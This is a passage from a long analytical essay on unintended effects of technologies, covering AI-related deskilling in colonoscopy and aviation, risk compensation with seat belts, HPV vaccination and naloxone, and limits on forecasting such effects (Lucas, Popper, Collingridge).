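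Unaided detection did not decline. Doctors who found adenomas in at least 25 per cent of patients before the software arrived improved even when working without it, while doctors with lower rates stayed about the same. But three years is long enough for doctors to improve through ordinary practice, which could hide a loss of skill caused by AI. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025) also points out that the study team included developers of the AI system.

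Henry and East noticed that doctors found 31 invasive cancers in the group examined without AI but only 16 in the group examined with it, and they suggest that the software may distract doctors with trivial growths. Okumura's team answered in *Reply to Henry and East* (2026) that the cancers averaged about 2 centimetres across, too large for AI to make much difference, and that the two groups of patients probably differed in ways the matching had missed. A difference between the groups is the more plausible explanation, but it also weakens the study's main result. If the patients examined without AI had more disease to find, their doctors would have seemed better at detecting it than they were.

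*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a prospective trial at three Norwegian clinics. Thirteen endoscopists performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The outcome was the share in which they found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
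|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group performed significantly worse after the software was removed than before it was introduced. For the experienced doctors, the odds ratio was 0.93, with an interval from 0.76 to 1.12. That interval excludes an odds ratio as low as the Polish estimate of 0.69, but not a fall of about 5 percentage points.

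Both results may be right, because the studies tested different things. The Polish doctors worked unaided on some days while using AI on others, whereas the Norwegian doctors worked unaided after they had stopped using AI altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may be temporary. The Norwegian study also excluded growths under 5 millimetres, which may be the ones the Polish doctors were missing. AI did not improve the experienced Norwegians' detection, so they may never have relied on it.

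Together, the studies do not establish whether AI lowers endoscopists' unaided detection. A large and lasting loss among experienced doctors looks unlikely, but a smaller loss while they are still using the software remains possible.

Trainees may never acquire the skill in the first place. Calafiore (2026), in *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*, describes an editorial warning that AI could hide a trainee's weakness until the AI is removed. The limited evidence from colonoscopy suggests otherwise. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that doctors who had trained with AI later did better on quality measures when working independently, but the study covered only six people.

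Evidence from programming and accounting is less encouraging. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes a randomised trial by the AI company Anthropic in which 52 software engineers completed a coding task. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50 per cent on a quiz about the task afterwards, compared with 67 per cent for those without. The article also describes a group of accountants who lost their automated software after using it for more than a decade and found they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

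### Pilots and the autopilot

Aviation has a much longer record. Lawrence Sperry demonstrated an autopilot in 1914, and by the 1980s computers could fly most of an airline journey. In her 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation", the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described how a machine takes over the routine work that kept operators in practice, yet operators must still step in when the machine fails, which is when they need the most skill.

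In a 2014 study, Stephen Casner and colleagues asked 16 airline pilots to fly routine and unusual scenarios in a Boeing 747 simulator, varied how much automation they could use, and graded their performance. The pilots could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand fairly well, even when they said they rarely practised. They had much more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding which navigation step came next, and recognising that an instrument had failed. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was on tended to do worse on these tasks.

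The study did not measure the same pilots before they had used automation, so it cannot show how much skill they had lost, but its results fit the suggestion that attention matters as well as practice. Other research has found more decline in manual control. When Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Juergen Hoermann had airline pilots fly a landing approach by hand in a simulator, those with less recent practice flew less precisely.

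American regulators had begun to act before Casner's results appeared. In January 2013 the Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand when conditions allowed. That November it issued a rule that gave airlines until March 2019 to add exercises to their training. The exercises include flying instrument departures and arrivals by hand, coping without a reliable airspeed reading, and recovering from a stall, in which the wings lose lift. The rule was only partly a response to automation, since Congress had ordered better stall training after a crash near Buffalo, New York, in 2009. Much of the training also concerns handling the aircraft, which Casner's pilots had retained better than the mental tasks.

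Some doctors want a similar arrangement. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues, 2025), a letter about the Polish study, recommends that hospitals schedule periods of work or simulation with the AI off and record performance with and without it separately. Recording both is sensible, but the Polish doctors already worked without AI on many days, so if AI did cause their decline, unaided work alone was not enough to prevent it. In simulator training, an instructor also tells the pilot what went wrong.

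### When the loss matters

A doctor who becomes worse without AI may still find more adenomas overall if the AI is nearly always on. Suppose doctors find an adenoma in 280 of every 1,000 colonoscopies before they ever use AI, and in 320 of every 1,000 with it. Once they are used to AI, they find an adenoma in only 220 of every 1,000 when it is off.

| Use of AI | Colonoscopies with an adenoma found, per 1,000 |
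|---|---|
| No AI | 280 |
| AI always on | 320 |
| AI off for 10% of colonoscopies | 310 |
| AI off for 50% of colonoscopies | 270 |

AI improves the total as long as the share of colonoscopies without it is below

(320 − 280) ÷ (320 − 220) = 40 per cent.

If the AI were less useful and raised detection only to 290, the limit would drop to 14 per cent (10 ÷ 70).

The share of colonoscopies done without AI may be substantial, because doctors can usually choose whether to use it. Barkun, Von Renteln and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Meets Expertise*, interviewed 13 Canadian endoscopists and found that most of those late in their careers had stopped using the software, mainly because its false alarms distracted them. Younger doctors relied on it more. The doctors who turn it off may therefore be those whose unaided skill has declined least, which would make the damage smaller than the table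 implies.

This calculation also assumes that colonoscopies without AI are no harder than the rest. In aviation, the situations in which pilots must fly without automation are usually harder. An autopilot that works on almost every flight can still leave pilots unprepared for the few on which they must take over. In June 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic and the autopilot disconnected. The crew stalled the aircraft, and all 228 people on board died.

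People also need skill while the machine is running if they are supposed to notice its mistakes. Robert Wachter, a doctor at the University of California, San Francisco, asks whether losing a skill matters, since the stethoscope made older ways of examining the chest obsolete without harm. In *¿La IA hace que los médicos se vuelvan peores?*, Rosenbluth contrasts this with the view of Omer Ahmad, a London gastroenterologist, who argues that AI differs because its performance can worsen as the world changes, so people must keep supervising it. An endoscopist who no longer searches independently would struggle to tell that the software had begun to miss adenomas.

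### Why trials of AI-assisted detection miss it

In the example above, a trial might randomly assign patients of doctors who already use AI to examinations with the AI on or off. The doctors would find adenomas in 32 per cent of patients with the AI on and 22 per cent with it off, a gain of 10 percentage points. The real gain over doctors who have never used AI is 4 points. The other 6 come from the doctors' lower unaided performance, which the trial would count as a benefit of AI.

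Budzyń and colleagues suggest that this has inflated the results of earlier trials. In their own data, detection was 2.9 points higher on days with AI than on days without it, but still 3.1 points lower than before the software arrived.

A trial can avoid the inflated result by using a comparison group of doctors who have never had AI. Dominitz, Gawron and McKee (2026) did this in *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy*, using records of more than 334,000 colonoscopies in American veterans' hospitals. Adenoma detection rose from 50.7 to 54.9 per cent at 42 randomly chosen sites that received the software and fell from 51.8 to 51.1 per cent at 97 sites that did not, a difference-in-differences of 4.9 points. Lower unaided skill among AI users cannot explain this gain, because the doctors at the comparison sites were not using the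 devices.

The design still could not detect deskilling, because it did not test the doctors at the AI sites with the software off. If their unaided rate had fallen from 50 to 40 per cent, the results would have looked the same. Dominitz and colleagues write that the effect on skill "remains undetermined". A trial could measure this effect by switching the software off for randomly chosen periods at some sites and comparing the change in unaided detection with the change among doctors who had never used AI. Doctors who have never used AI are becoming harder to find. Dominitz told GI & Hepatology News, in *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*, that the veterans' health system had decided, based on the results, to buy the software for all its hospitals.

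## Feared side effects that were small or absent

Korea's thyroid operations and the rise in heroin deaths are well documented because they alarmed people. Cases that people remember because they were surprising cannot show how often surprises happen. Suppose critics predict 100 side effects and 10 occur, and researchers write about nine of those 10 but only nine of the 90 that did not occur. Someone who read all 18 accounts would conclude that half the predictions came true, when only a tenth did.

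Critics often predict that safety measures will lead to risk compensation, in which people whom a measure has made safer take more risks. Mantzari, Rubin and Marteau (2020), in *Is risk compensation threatening public health in the covid-19 pandemic?*, note that some writers use the term for any increase in risky behaviour, while others assume that people hold their risk at a fixed level, so that the riskier behaviour cancels the whole gain in safety. If it cancels only part of the gain, people are still safer than they were without the measure.

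### Seat belts and driving

The first federal rules on car safety in the United States date from 1966. Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't* lists seat belts, padded instrument panels, dual brakes and energy-absorbing steering columns among the features that became compulsory in those years. Engineering studies implied that yearly road deaths would have been 20 per cent higher without such devices. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that this estimate left out changes in how people drive. If a crash is less likely to hurt them, he reasoned, drivers have less reason to be careful and will drive more carelessly.

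Deaths equal the number of accidents multiplied by the deaths per accident. Suppose 1,000 accidents used to kill 12 people and the devices reduce this to 10. If drivers then have 1,200 accidents, 12 people die again. In general, if a device cuts deaths per accident by a share *g*, accidents must rise by *g* ÷ (1 − *g*) to cancel the benefit. A driver's seat belt does not protect pedestrians, so riskier driving should also kill more of them.

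Peltzman used national trends to estimate what the death rate would have been without the rules, and found that the actual rate was no lower. Fewer car occupants died, but more pedestrians did, and non-fatal accidents increased. The Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023) quotes the result he was most confident of, that regulation "has not affected the highway death rate".

Later studies disagreed about the size of the response. *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) found some riskier driving, but much too little to cancel the engineering gains. *Automobile safety regulations and death reductions in the United States* (Robertson, 1981) used data on 236,000 vehicles in fatal crashes to estimate that the standards had prevented about 37,000 deaths between 1975 and 1978. Regulated cars also had somewhat fewer fatal collisions with pedestrians, though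 better brakes could explain that even if people drove less carefully. *Buckle up or slow down?* (Chirinko and Harper, 1993) supported Peltzman by finding an important offsetting response, but could not estimate it precisely.

State laws requiring seat belt use allowed a better test. New York's took effect in December 1984, and by 1997 every state except New Hampshire had passed one. *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* (Cohen and Einav, 2003) covers all 50 states and Washington, DC, from 1983 to 1997. Simply comparing belt use with deaths would have been misleading, because people are more likely to buckle up where the roads are dangerous, which makes seat belts appear to increase deaths.

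Cohen and Einav therefore used only the changes in belt use that the laws produced. The laws raised belt use by about 22 percentage points where police could stop a driver just for not wearing a belt (primary enforcement), and by about 11 where police first had to stop the driver for something else. Each extra percentage point of belt use saved an estimated 136 lives a year.

Deaths among pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists did not change significantly as seat belt use rose. The margin of error runs from a 2.8 per cent fall to a 2 per cent rise in these deaths for every 10 per cent increase in belt use. At the top of that range, about 300 more of these people would die each year if belt use rose from 68 to 90 per cent, but Cohen and Einav expected the same increase to save 1,500 to 3,000 lives.

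Deaths among car occupants fell, even though they include crashes that pedestrian deaths miss, such as a driver speeding alone into a tree. The fall was much smaller than the government's forecast of 5,536 lives saved a year for that increase in belt use. Cohen and Einav attribute the shortfall to how the government measured belt use, but less careful driving by belted drivers could also explain part of it.

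*Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* (Anderson, Liang and Sabia, 2022) extended the data to 2019, by which time another 21 states had adopted primary enforcement. It also used a newer estimator that avoids the weighting problem Hull examined. Primary enforcement reduced occupant deaths by 5 to 9 per cent, and the main estimates show no effect on deaths among people outside the car. But when states were weighted by population, three of four estimates showed an increase in deaths outside the car after a state adopted primary enforcement. A small amount of risk compensation therefore remains possible, although a complete offset does not fit the fall in occupant deaths.

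Peltzman now calls his study "a primitive piece of work" that he would ask an undergraduate to redo. In Peltzman and Strong's *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, he stands by the theory, says the size of the response is still debated, and adds that he never advised anyone against wearing a seat belt.

### The HPV vaccine and sexual activity

The human papillomavirus (HPV) spreads through sex, and some types cause cervical cancer. A vaccine against the most dangerous types became available in 2006, and health services aimed it at girls who were not yet sexually active. Critics feared that vaccinated girls would feel safe from every sexually transmitted infection and so have more partners or stop using condoms.

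In *Sexual Activity–Related Outcomes After Human Papillomavirus Vaccination of 11- to 12-Year-Olds*, Bednarczyk, Davis and colleagues (2012) followed 1,398 American girls, 493 of them vaccinated, for up to three years. They counted tests for and diagnoses of pregnancy and sexually transmitted infections, along with contraceptive advice. The combined rate of these outcomes was 29 per cent higher among vaccinated girls, with a margin of error from 8 per cent lower to 80 per cent higher. The study was too small to show that vaccination had no effect, though other researchers often cited it as evidence of that.

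Jena and colleagues (2015), in *Incidence of sexually transmitted infections after human papillomavirus vaccination among adolescent females*, used insurance records and a difference-in-differences analysis to compare vaccinated girls with unvaccinated girls of the same age. The vaccinated girls already had a higher infection rate in the year before vaccination, so their higher rate in the year after (6.8 per 1,000, compared with 4.2 per 1,000) does not by itself show that vaccination had an effect.

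| | Girls | Infected in the year before | Infected in the year after | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccinated | 21,610 | 94 | 147 | 56% |
| Unvaccinated | 186,501 | 522 | 781 | 50% |

The increases in infection rates among vaccinated and unvaccinated girls did not differ significantly (odds ratio 1.05, confidence interval 0.80 to 1.38). The rate rose by about 1.1 per 1,000 more among vaccinated girls. Chance could explain this difference, and so could ageing, if infection rates rise in proportion to each group's starting rate.

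The most convincing study comes from Ontario, which began offering free vaccination in schools in September 2007 to girls in grade 8, who are about 13. *Effect of human papillomavirus (HPV) vaccination on clinical indicators of sexual behaviour* (Smith, Kaufman and colleagues, 2014) compared girls born before the eligibility cut-off of 1 January 1994 with girls born after it. Parents did not choose birth dates with the vaccine in mind, so the two groups should have been alike in other ways. About 51 per cent of the eligible girls received all three doses by the end of grade 9, compared with fewer than 1 per cent of the others.

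Of the 260,493 girls in the study, 5.9 per cent became pregnant or caught a sexually transmitted infection other than HPV between grades 10 and 12. Smith and colleagues estimated that vaccination multiplied this risk by 0.96, with a confidence interval from 0.81 to 1.14, so an increase of more than about 14 per cent is unlikely. Some clinics probably recorded genital warts, which the vaccine prevents, as other infections, and this could have hidden a small rise. The study also found no increase in pregnancies, which this recording error would not affect.

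A few results do link HPV vaccination to riskier sexual behavior. In *Changes in (risk) behavior and HPV knowledge among Dutch girls*, vaccinated girls were more likely to be sexually active, the gap grew over two years, and they used condoms less with steady partners, though they reported slightly fewer lifetime partners. In a Ugandan study, *Cervical cancer risk perceptions, sexual risk behaviors and sexually transmitted infections*, vaccinated young women first had sex at 15.5 on average, compared with 16.1 for unvaccinated women. Both studies compared vaccinated and unvaccinated groups, which can differ in many other ways. For example, the vaccinated Dutch girls were also more likely to drink alcohol.

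In *Effects of human papillomavirus (HPV) vaccination programmes on community rates*, Henschke, Bergman and colleagues (2025) reviewed six studies of whether vaccination increases sexual activity, including the Ontario one. They concluded with moderate certainty that it does not.

### Naloxone and opioid use

Naloxone reverses an opioid overdose by restoring the person's breathing. By 2017, every American state had passed a law making it easier for drug users, their families and other laypeople to obtain it. The economists Jennifer Doleac and Anita Mukherjee compared states that passed their laws at different times and found that opioid-related emergency visits and thefts rose afterwards, while deaths did not fall overall. They think some people may use more opioids because naloxone makes overdoses less deadly.

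Neither measure clearly shows that people took more risks. A person revived by naloxone may go to hospital instead of dying at home, which adds an emergency visit even if nobody has changed their behaviour. Survivors may also continue to use drugs and steal to pay for them. The review *How do naloxone-based interventions work to reduce overdose deaths* also criticises this research for not explaining which local conditions would lead people to use more drugs.

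*A Critical Review of the Social and Behavioral Contributions* cites two other studies which found that the laws saved lives, with overdose deaths falling by 9 to 14 per cent. *Opioid overdose prevention and naloxone rescue kits* describes lower death rates in communities where programmes handed out naloxone and taught people to use it. It also reports that studies of heroin users found no clear evidence of risk compensation.

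*Systematic Evaluation of State Policy Interventions Targeting the US Opioid Epidemic, 2007-2018* found, by contrast, that deaths from heroin, synthetic opioids and cocaine rose after states passed naloxone laws and two kinds of restriction on prescribing. The researchers suggest that such policies pushed people towards illegal drugs. That is plausible for the prescribing restrictions, but naloxone laws do not make prescription pills harder to get.

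Fentanyl makes all these comparisons difficult. It spread in the same years, at different speeds in different places, and states with rising deaths had the most reason to pass a law. The law could therefore appear to cause deaths that fentanyl caused. If fentanyl reached the comparison states later, the law could also appear to produce a relative improvement that would have happened anyway.

A naloxone access law may also lead few people to obtain the drug. Experts surveyed for *Expert views on state-level naloxone access laws* expected pharmacy sales to reduce deaths only modestly, because price and stigma deter buyers and community programmes reach more of the people at risk. If naloxone prevented a tenth of overdose deaths, overdoses would have to rise by 11 per cent (0.1 ÷ 0.9) to cancel the benefit. But deaths would also stay the same if nobody used the law, even if behaviour became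 no riskier. There is better evidence that handing out naloxone saves lives than that it encourages drug use, but it is still unclear whether the state laws changed behaviour.

### When people change their behaviour

Racing drivers did behave as Peltzman predicted. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* found that Formula One drivers became more reckless as their cars became safer between 1963 and 1973, which left the number of driver casualties about the same. A racing driver knows how well his car protects him, and he wins by going faster. A commuter saves only a minute or two by driving aggressively and risks a fine, and he probably stops noticing his seat belt after a while.

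The HPV vaccine and naloxone also give people little reason to take more risks. The vaccine prevents a disease that usually appears many years after infection, and a vaccinated girl can still become pregnant or catch other infections. Naloxone causes withdrawal, which people who use opioids very much want to avoid, and someone else usually has to be there to give it.

Seat belts, vaccines and naloxone leave people free to carry on as before, so nobody has to look for a substitute. The tamper-resistant OxyContin tablet, however, took away something people were dependent on. They noticed at once, and many could buy heroin instead.

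Such differences are easy to find once the results are known. HIV pre-exposure prophylaxis (PrEP), a drug taken to prevent HIV infection, is a harder test. Users know that they are protected, many would prefer sex without condoms, and the drug can replace condoms as protection against HIV, so one would expect users to take many more risks. Mantzari and colleagues give more weight to a review of randomised trials, which found no increase in other sexually transmitted infections, than to an earlier review of observational studies, which found riskier behaviour.

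Randomised trials are usually better evidence, but some of the PrEP trials gave the comparison group a placebo. Participants did not know whether they had the real drug, so both groups had the same reason to be careful. Such a trial would show no difference in risk-taking between the groups even if people who knew they were protected took many more risks. PrEP may therefore be a real case of risk compensation.

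### The cost of a false fear

Smith and colleagues report that parents' fears about promiscuity were a major reason for refusing the HPV vaccine. Henschke and colleagues found that girls vaccinated by the age of 16 had an 80 per cent lower risk of cervical cancer. If 100 girls in a region would develop the disease without the vaccine, vaccinating all of them by 16 would prevent about 80 cases. If a quarter of their parents refused because of these fears, about 20 of those 80 cases would still occur. Delaying vaccination also reduces protection, because the vaccine works less well once girls are older.

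Concern about risk compensation has also slowed the distribution of naloxone and influenced advice on face masks. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, the World Health Organization warned that wearing medical masks unnecessarily could lead people to neglect hand washing. Mantzari and colleagues found six randomised trials that had measured hand hygiene among people given masks. None found that they washed their hands less, and in two trials they reported washing them more. All six trials predated the pandemic and dealt with other respiratory infections.

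## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The table compares the twelve cases. "Time until noticed" runs from the spread of the technology to the first published evidence of the effect or the first official response. A dash means the column does not apply.

| Case | Technical aim met? | Second-order effect | Who foresaw it | What they got wrong | Time until noticed | Reversed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
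| Dialysis under Medicare | Yes | Older patients, little home treatment, for-profit chains | Actuaries, but only the cost | Probably left out extra elderly patients | About 4 years | Home treatment has partly recovered |
| Prenatal ultrasound | Yes | Shortage of girls | Etzioni and others, 1968–75 | Place, or how popular abortion would be | Under 10 years | South Korea yes, China and India partly |
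| Thyroid scans in South Korea | Yes | Unnecessary operations | No known forecast, though autopsies implied it | – | 11 to 15 years | Partly, then diagnoses rose again |
| Tamper-resistant OxyContin | Yes | More heroin deaths | No known forecast, though economics implied it | – | 2 years | No |
| Electronic records and AI scribes | Partly | Fuller notes and larger bills | RAND saw that payment rules mattered | Did not model extra billing | About 4 years | No |
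| Cash machines | Yes | More branches, so teller jobs lasted | No known forecast | Popular belief had the direction wrong until 2007 | Decades | Yes, after 2007 |
| AI in radiology | For a growing list of tasks | Feared job losses, absent so far | Hinton, 2016 | Timing and demand | – | – |
| AI in colonoscopy | Yes | Possibly weaker unaided detection | European guideline, 2019 | No known estimate of size | About 4 years | Unclear |
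| Autopilot | Yes | Some loss of flying skill | Bainbridge, 1983 | No known estimate of size | Decades | Regulators added training, result unclear |
| Seat belts | Yes | Feared riskier driving, small or absent | Peltzman, 1975 | Size | – | – |
| HPV vaccine | Yes | Feared riskier sex, absent in the best studies | Critics | Whether it would happen | – | – |
| Naloxone | Yes | Feared rise in drug use, unclear | Critics | Unsettled | – | – |

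### What drove the responses

Substitution drove the rise in heroin deaths. It also led to the decline of teller jobs, when customers began to use their phones instead of visiting a branch. Until then, teller jobs had survived because branches became cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them. Lower costs also increase the use of fuel-efficient cars. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, people drive more when each mile costs less, which cancels up to a third of the fuel saved.

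New information mattered in both ultrasound cases, but it had little effect alone. American parents could also learn the sex of a fetus, and most did not act on it. Ultrasound had a larger effect in China and India, where many parents already preferred sons, and in South Korean thyroid clinics, where patients feared cancer and the clinics were paid for every scan and biopsy.

Lack of practice is the likely cause of skill loss in aviation and the suspected cause in colonoscopy. The loss is hard to observe because it shows only when pilots or doctors work without automated help.

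Payment rules come up most often in these cases. They shaped the dialysis industry, thyroid screening and hospital billing, and they still protect radiologists' jobs. Home dialysis is a fairly direct test of how much they matter. Its use declined in the United States partly because patients got older, but *Financial Incentives to Facilities and Clinicians Treating Patients With End-stage Kidney Disease* cites an estimate that up to 85 per cent of patients may be suitable for it. In 2019 only 12.6 per cent of Medicare's dialysis patients were treated at home. In Australia, Canada, Denmark, Hong Kong and New Zealand the share ranged from a quarter to more than half.

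In 2004 Medicare stopped paying doctors a flat sum for each dialysis patient they looked after in clinics and began paying them more if they visited the patient often. The dialysis machines stayed the same, but *Effects of Physician Payment Reform on Provision of Home Dialysis* (2016) compared people who started dialysis in the three years before the change with those who started in the three years after, and concluded that the new payments had reduced home treatment.

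### Direction, size, timing and place

In seven of the twelve cases (the first five in the table, colonoscopy and the autopilot), somebody forecast the direction of the effect or could have worked it out from facts already published. The effect in colonoscopy is still in doubt. A forecaster mainly had to ask who would gain by responding, and how. For example, a hospital that is paid more when it records a complication will probably record more of them.

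This method works less well when two forces oppose each other. Cash machines reduced the number of tellers in each branch but increased the number of branches. Seat belts protect drivers but may also make them less careful. The direction of the net effect depends on which force is larger, so a forecaster who cannot estimate their sizes cannot be sure of the direction. Most of the forecasts in the table that got the direction wrong involved opposing forces.

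The size of an effect was hard to predict even when its direction was clear. Autopsy studies differed sevenfold on how common hidden thyroid tumours are, and nobody knew how many people would pay for a scan. Timing was no easier to predict. Etzioni wrote only "soon", and Hinton has changed the date in his forecast about radiologists several times.

The severity of the overdose crisis varied enormously by state. NBER's *The Enduring Impacts of OxyContin Reformulation* reports that between 2009 and 2017 the yearly rate of fatal overdoses grew by 27 per 100,000 people in the ten worst-affected states and by less than one in the ten least affected. The reformulated tablet was only one cause of that gap. Still, Alpert and colleagues ranked the states using surveys from before 2010, so a regulator who had expected people to switch to heroin could have roughly mapped where this would happen. Nobody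 is known to have used the surveys this way.

### A cost forecast and the institutions behind it

Over the dialysis programme's first four years, Medicare spent only 16 per cent more than the actuaries had estimated for the group they were asked about. The actuaries had an advantage that most forecasters lack, because Medicare controlled the price of a dialysis session. The programme's cost was the number of patients multiplied by the cost per patient, so when patient numbers rose, Congress could limit spending by holding the price down or cutting it.

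Nobody had that kind of control over who received treatment or who owned the clinics. In a 1972 memorandum, the federal health department expected the programme to level out at about 35,000 patients. In 1991 the Institute of Medicine, working from more than fifteen years of records, projected nearly 250,000 by 2000. The programme had almost 300,000 patients by 1998.

Cost forecasts can fail too. According to King, the original estimates for Medicare's hospital insurance assumed that hospital costs would rise no faster than earnings after 1971. In August 1964 an insurance executive, H. Lewis Reitz, told the Senate Finance Committee that this was doubtful because hospital costs had been rising faster than earnings for years. King thinks Reitz's side had identified a key source of the later error. The dialysis programme therefore does not show that costs are generally predictable.

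### The Lucas critique

Some of these failures happened because data were missing or because nobody asked the relevant questions. According to three well-known arguments, certain forecasts must fail even with more data.

The economist Robert Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), was writing about models that governments used to compare economic policies. Such a model has the form

*y*ₜ₊₁ = *F*(*y*ₜ, *x*ₜ, *θ*, *ε*ₜ),

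where *y* is the state of the economy, *x* is policy, *ε* is chance and *θ* is a set of numbers, estimated from past data, that describe how people behave. To compare two policies, economists changed *x* and kept *θ* the same. Lucas objected that *θ* summarises decisions people made under the old policy. If the government adopts a new rule, people who understand it will decide differently, and *θ* will change.

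His best-known example is the relation between inflation and output. Suppose businesses produce more when prices rise faster than they expected, because each mistakes general inflation for extra demand for its own product. Inflation has averaged 2 per cent, and each point above that has raised output by half a per cent. A forecaster using past data would predict that 5 per cent inflation will raise output by 1.5 per cent. But if the government aims for 5 per cent every year, businesses come to expect it and the gain disappears.

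Senator Hartke made this error when he forecast how many dialysis patients could return to work. The work rate depended on the old rule for choosing patients, so it could not hold once that rule changed.

Peltzman's 1975 argument about seat belts followed the same logic as Lucas's, but later studies found that drivers changed their behaviour little, if at all. Lucas's argument shows which numbers may change when a rule changes, but not by how much, and sometimes the old estimate is good enough.

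Even a large change in the estimated size of an effect may leave its direction the same. Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson had estimated how a tax credit introduced in 1962 affected business investment. Lucas recalculated the effect assuming firms knew the rule by which the government set the credit, and found it might be several times larger than they had estimated. He noted that this reinforced their qualitative conclusion.

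Lucas wrote that his argument was "of only occasional significance" for short-term forecasts, and that economists might predict the response to a rule that the public had discussed and understood. The best reply to his critique is to measure behaviour under several rules and estimate how *θ* changes with the rule. The American seat belt laws allowed this because some states enforced them more strictly than others. There is seldom such a record for a new technology. Lucas thought the novelty of the 1962 credit made its effect difficult, and perhaps impossible, to estimate accurately.

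Treating the government's rule as fixed from outside is also a problem. Grossman reports in *Counterfactuals, Forecasts, and Choice-Theoretic Modelling of Policy* that Thomas Cooley, Stephen LeRoy and Neil Raymon applied the critique to the method Lucas and Thomas Sargent had proposed for evaluating policy. Grossman's remedy is to model officials' choices as well. A forecast of Medicare's 1990 spending on dialysis would have needed such a model, because Congress cut payments to providers during the 1980s.

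### Popper's argument about future knowledge

The philosopher Karl Popper argued more broadly in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) that nobody can predict the future course of history. He reasoned that the growth of knowledge strongly influences human history, and that nobody can predict this growth by scientific methods, because anyone who could state a future discovery today would already have made it. Popper had Marxism in mind, but as Mises Wire points out, his argument applies to any view that claims to predict history's course.

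Rinehart's 1975 forecast that selective abortion was unlikely to become popular fits the argument well, because Rinehart did not foresee cheap ultrasound. Similarly, an economist studying cash machines in 1985 could hardly have anticipated smartphones.

Yet most of the effects in the table did not depend on later discoveries. In 2010 regulators already knew that heroin could replace oxycodone. Pathologists had published the figures on hidden thyroid tumours long before Korean clinics began selling scans, and American hospitals had always known that a fuller record could bring a higher payment. So Popper's argument explains only a few of the surprises, mainly those that took decades to develop.

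The argument's second step is also too strong if it covers every kind of prediction about knowledge, because forecasting that a field will reach a goal is much easier than forecasting the discovery that gets it there. Hinton could predict that researchers would build an AI system that read some scans as well as a radiologist without knowing how it would read them. He was right, though he expected it too soon.

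An outcome can also be partly predictable when something that influences it is not. The actuaries of 1972 could not foresee medical research over the next four years, but their estimates for those years were fairly good. Popper accepted conditional predictions like these, in which a particular result follows if certain conditions hold. His argument is much stronger against predictions of history as a whole, which were its target.

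### Forecasts that change behaviour

The remaining argument is based on Merton's fifth source of failure, the prediction that alters what it predicts. A forecast describes what would happen if nobody read it, so people can make it wrong by responding to it.

South Korea's thyroid warning is the clearest example. Thyroid operations fell steeply within a year, probably in large part because of the publicity, so a forecast based on the earlier figures would have been far too high.

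In 1954 Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, gave what is still the best reply. A forecaster can allow for the public's reaction and look for a number that remains correct after people have heard it. Suppose that surgeons would perform 40,000 operations next year if nobody published a forecast, and that for every two operations in a published forecast, one patient decides against surgery. If the forecast is *F*, the actual number is

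40,000 − *F* ÷ 2.

A forecast of 40,000 operations would deter 20,000 patients, so only 20,000 operations would take place. A forecast of 26,667 would deter about 13,333 of the 40,000 patients and prove correct. A public forecast can therefore be correct even if people react to it. In practice, though, the forecaster must know how strongly people will react, and there is usually no evidence about that before the first warning.

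This problem arises only if people hear a forecast, believe it and can act on it. Few of the forecasts in the table met all three conditions. Warnings in American journals about choosing children's sex did not stop parents in Seoul or Delhi from doing so. Some forecasts also change behaviour without affecting their own accuracy. When parents refused the HPV vaccine for fear of promiscuity, their refusal did not affect whether vaccinated girls would take more risks.

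### The Collingridge dilemma

Officials who cannot forecast an effect might wait until it appears and then correct it. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, explained in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) why this is also difficult. While a technology is new, people can still change it but do not know enough about its harms to justify doing so. *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (Technology Liberation Front, 2018) quotes his summary of this stage: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time people know enough, businesses and habits have formed around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive.

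The early half of the dilemma is too strong for several of the cases, in which the direction of the effect was easier to foresee than its size. Writers warned about sex selection more than a decade before scanners spread through Asia, and the European guideline on colonoscopy mentioned deskilling before the Polish centres installed their software. But they did not say how large the effect would be. The medical benefits of ultrasound were obvious in 1980, so a health minister could not have justified keeping it from pregnant women because of a harm of unknown size.

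The later half of the dilemma, that a technology is hard to control once it is established, has clearer exceptions. Thyroid cancer diagnoses in South Korea fell steeply after 2012, more than a decade after the scans began to spread, without any new law or equipment. The country's sex ratio at birth returned to normal while ultrasound remained in routine use, mainly, it seems, because parents stopped preferring sons. A forecaster who relied on the dilemma in 1990 would not have expected the ratio to recover.

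In these cases, people's response to the technology changed while the technology stayed in place. OxyContin is the reverse case. Purdue could have altered the tablet again quite easily, but people who had moved to heroin would not necessarily have moved back. Powell and Pacula found that the illegal market had grown and changed by then. The ability to change a product is therefore a poor guide to whether its second-order effects can be controlled.

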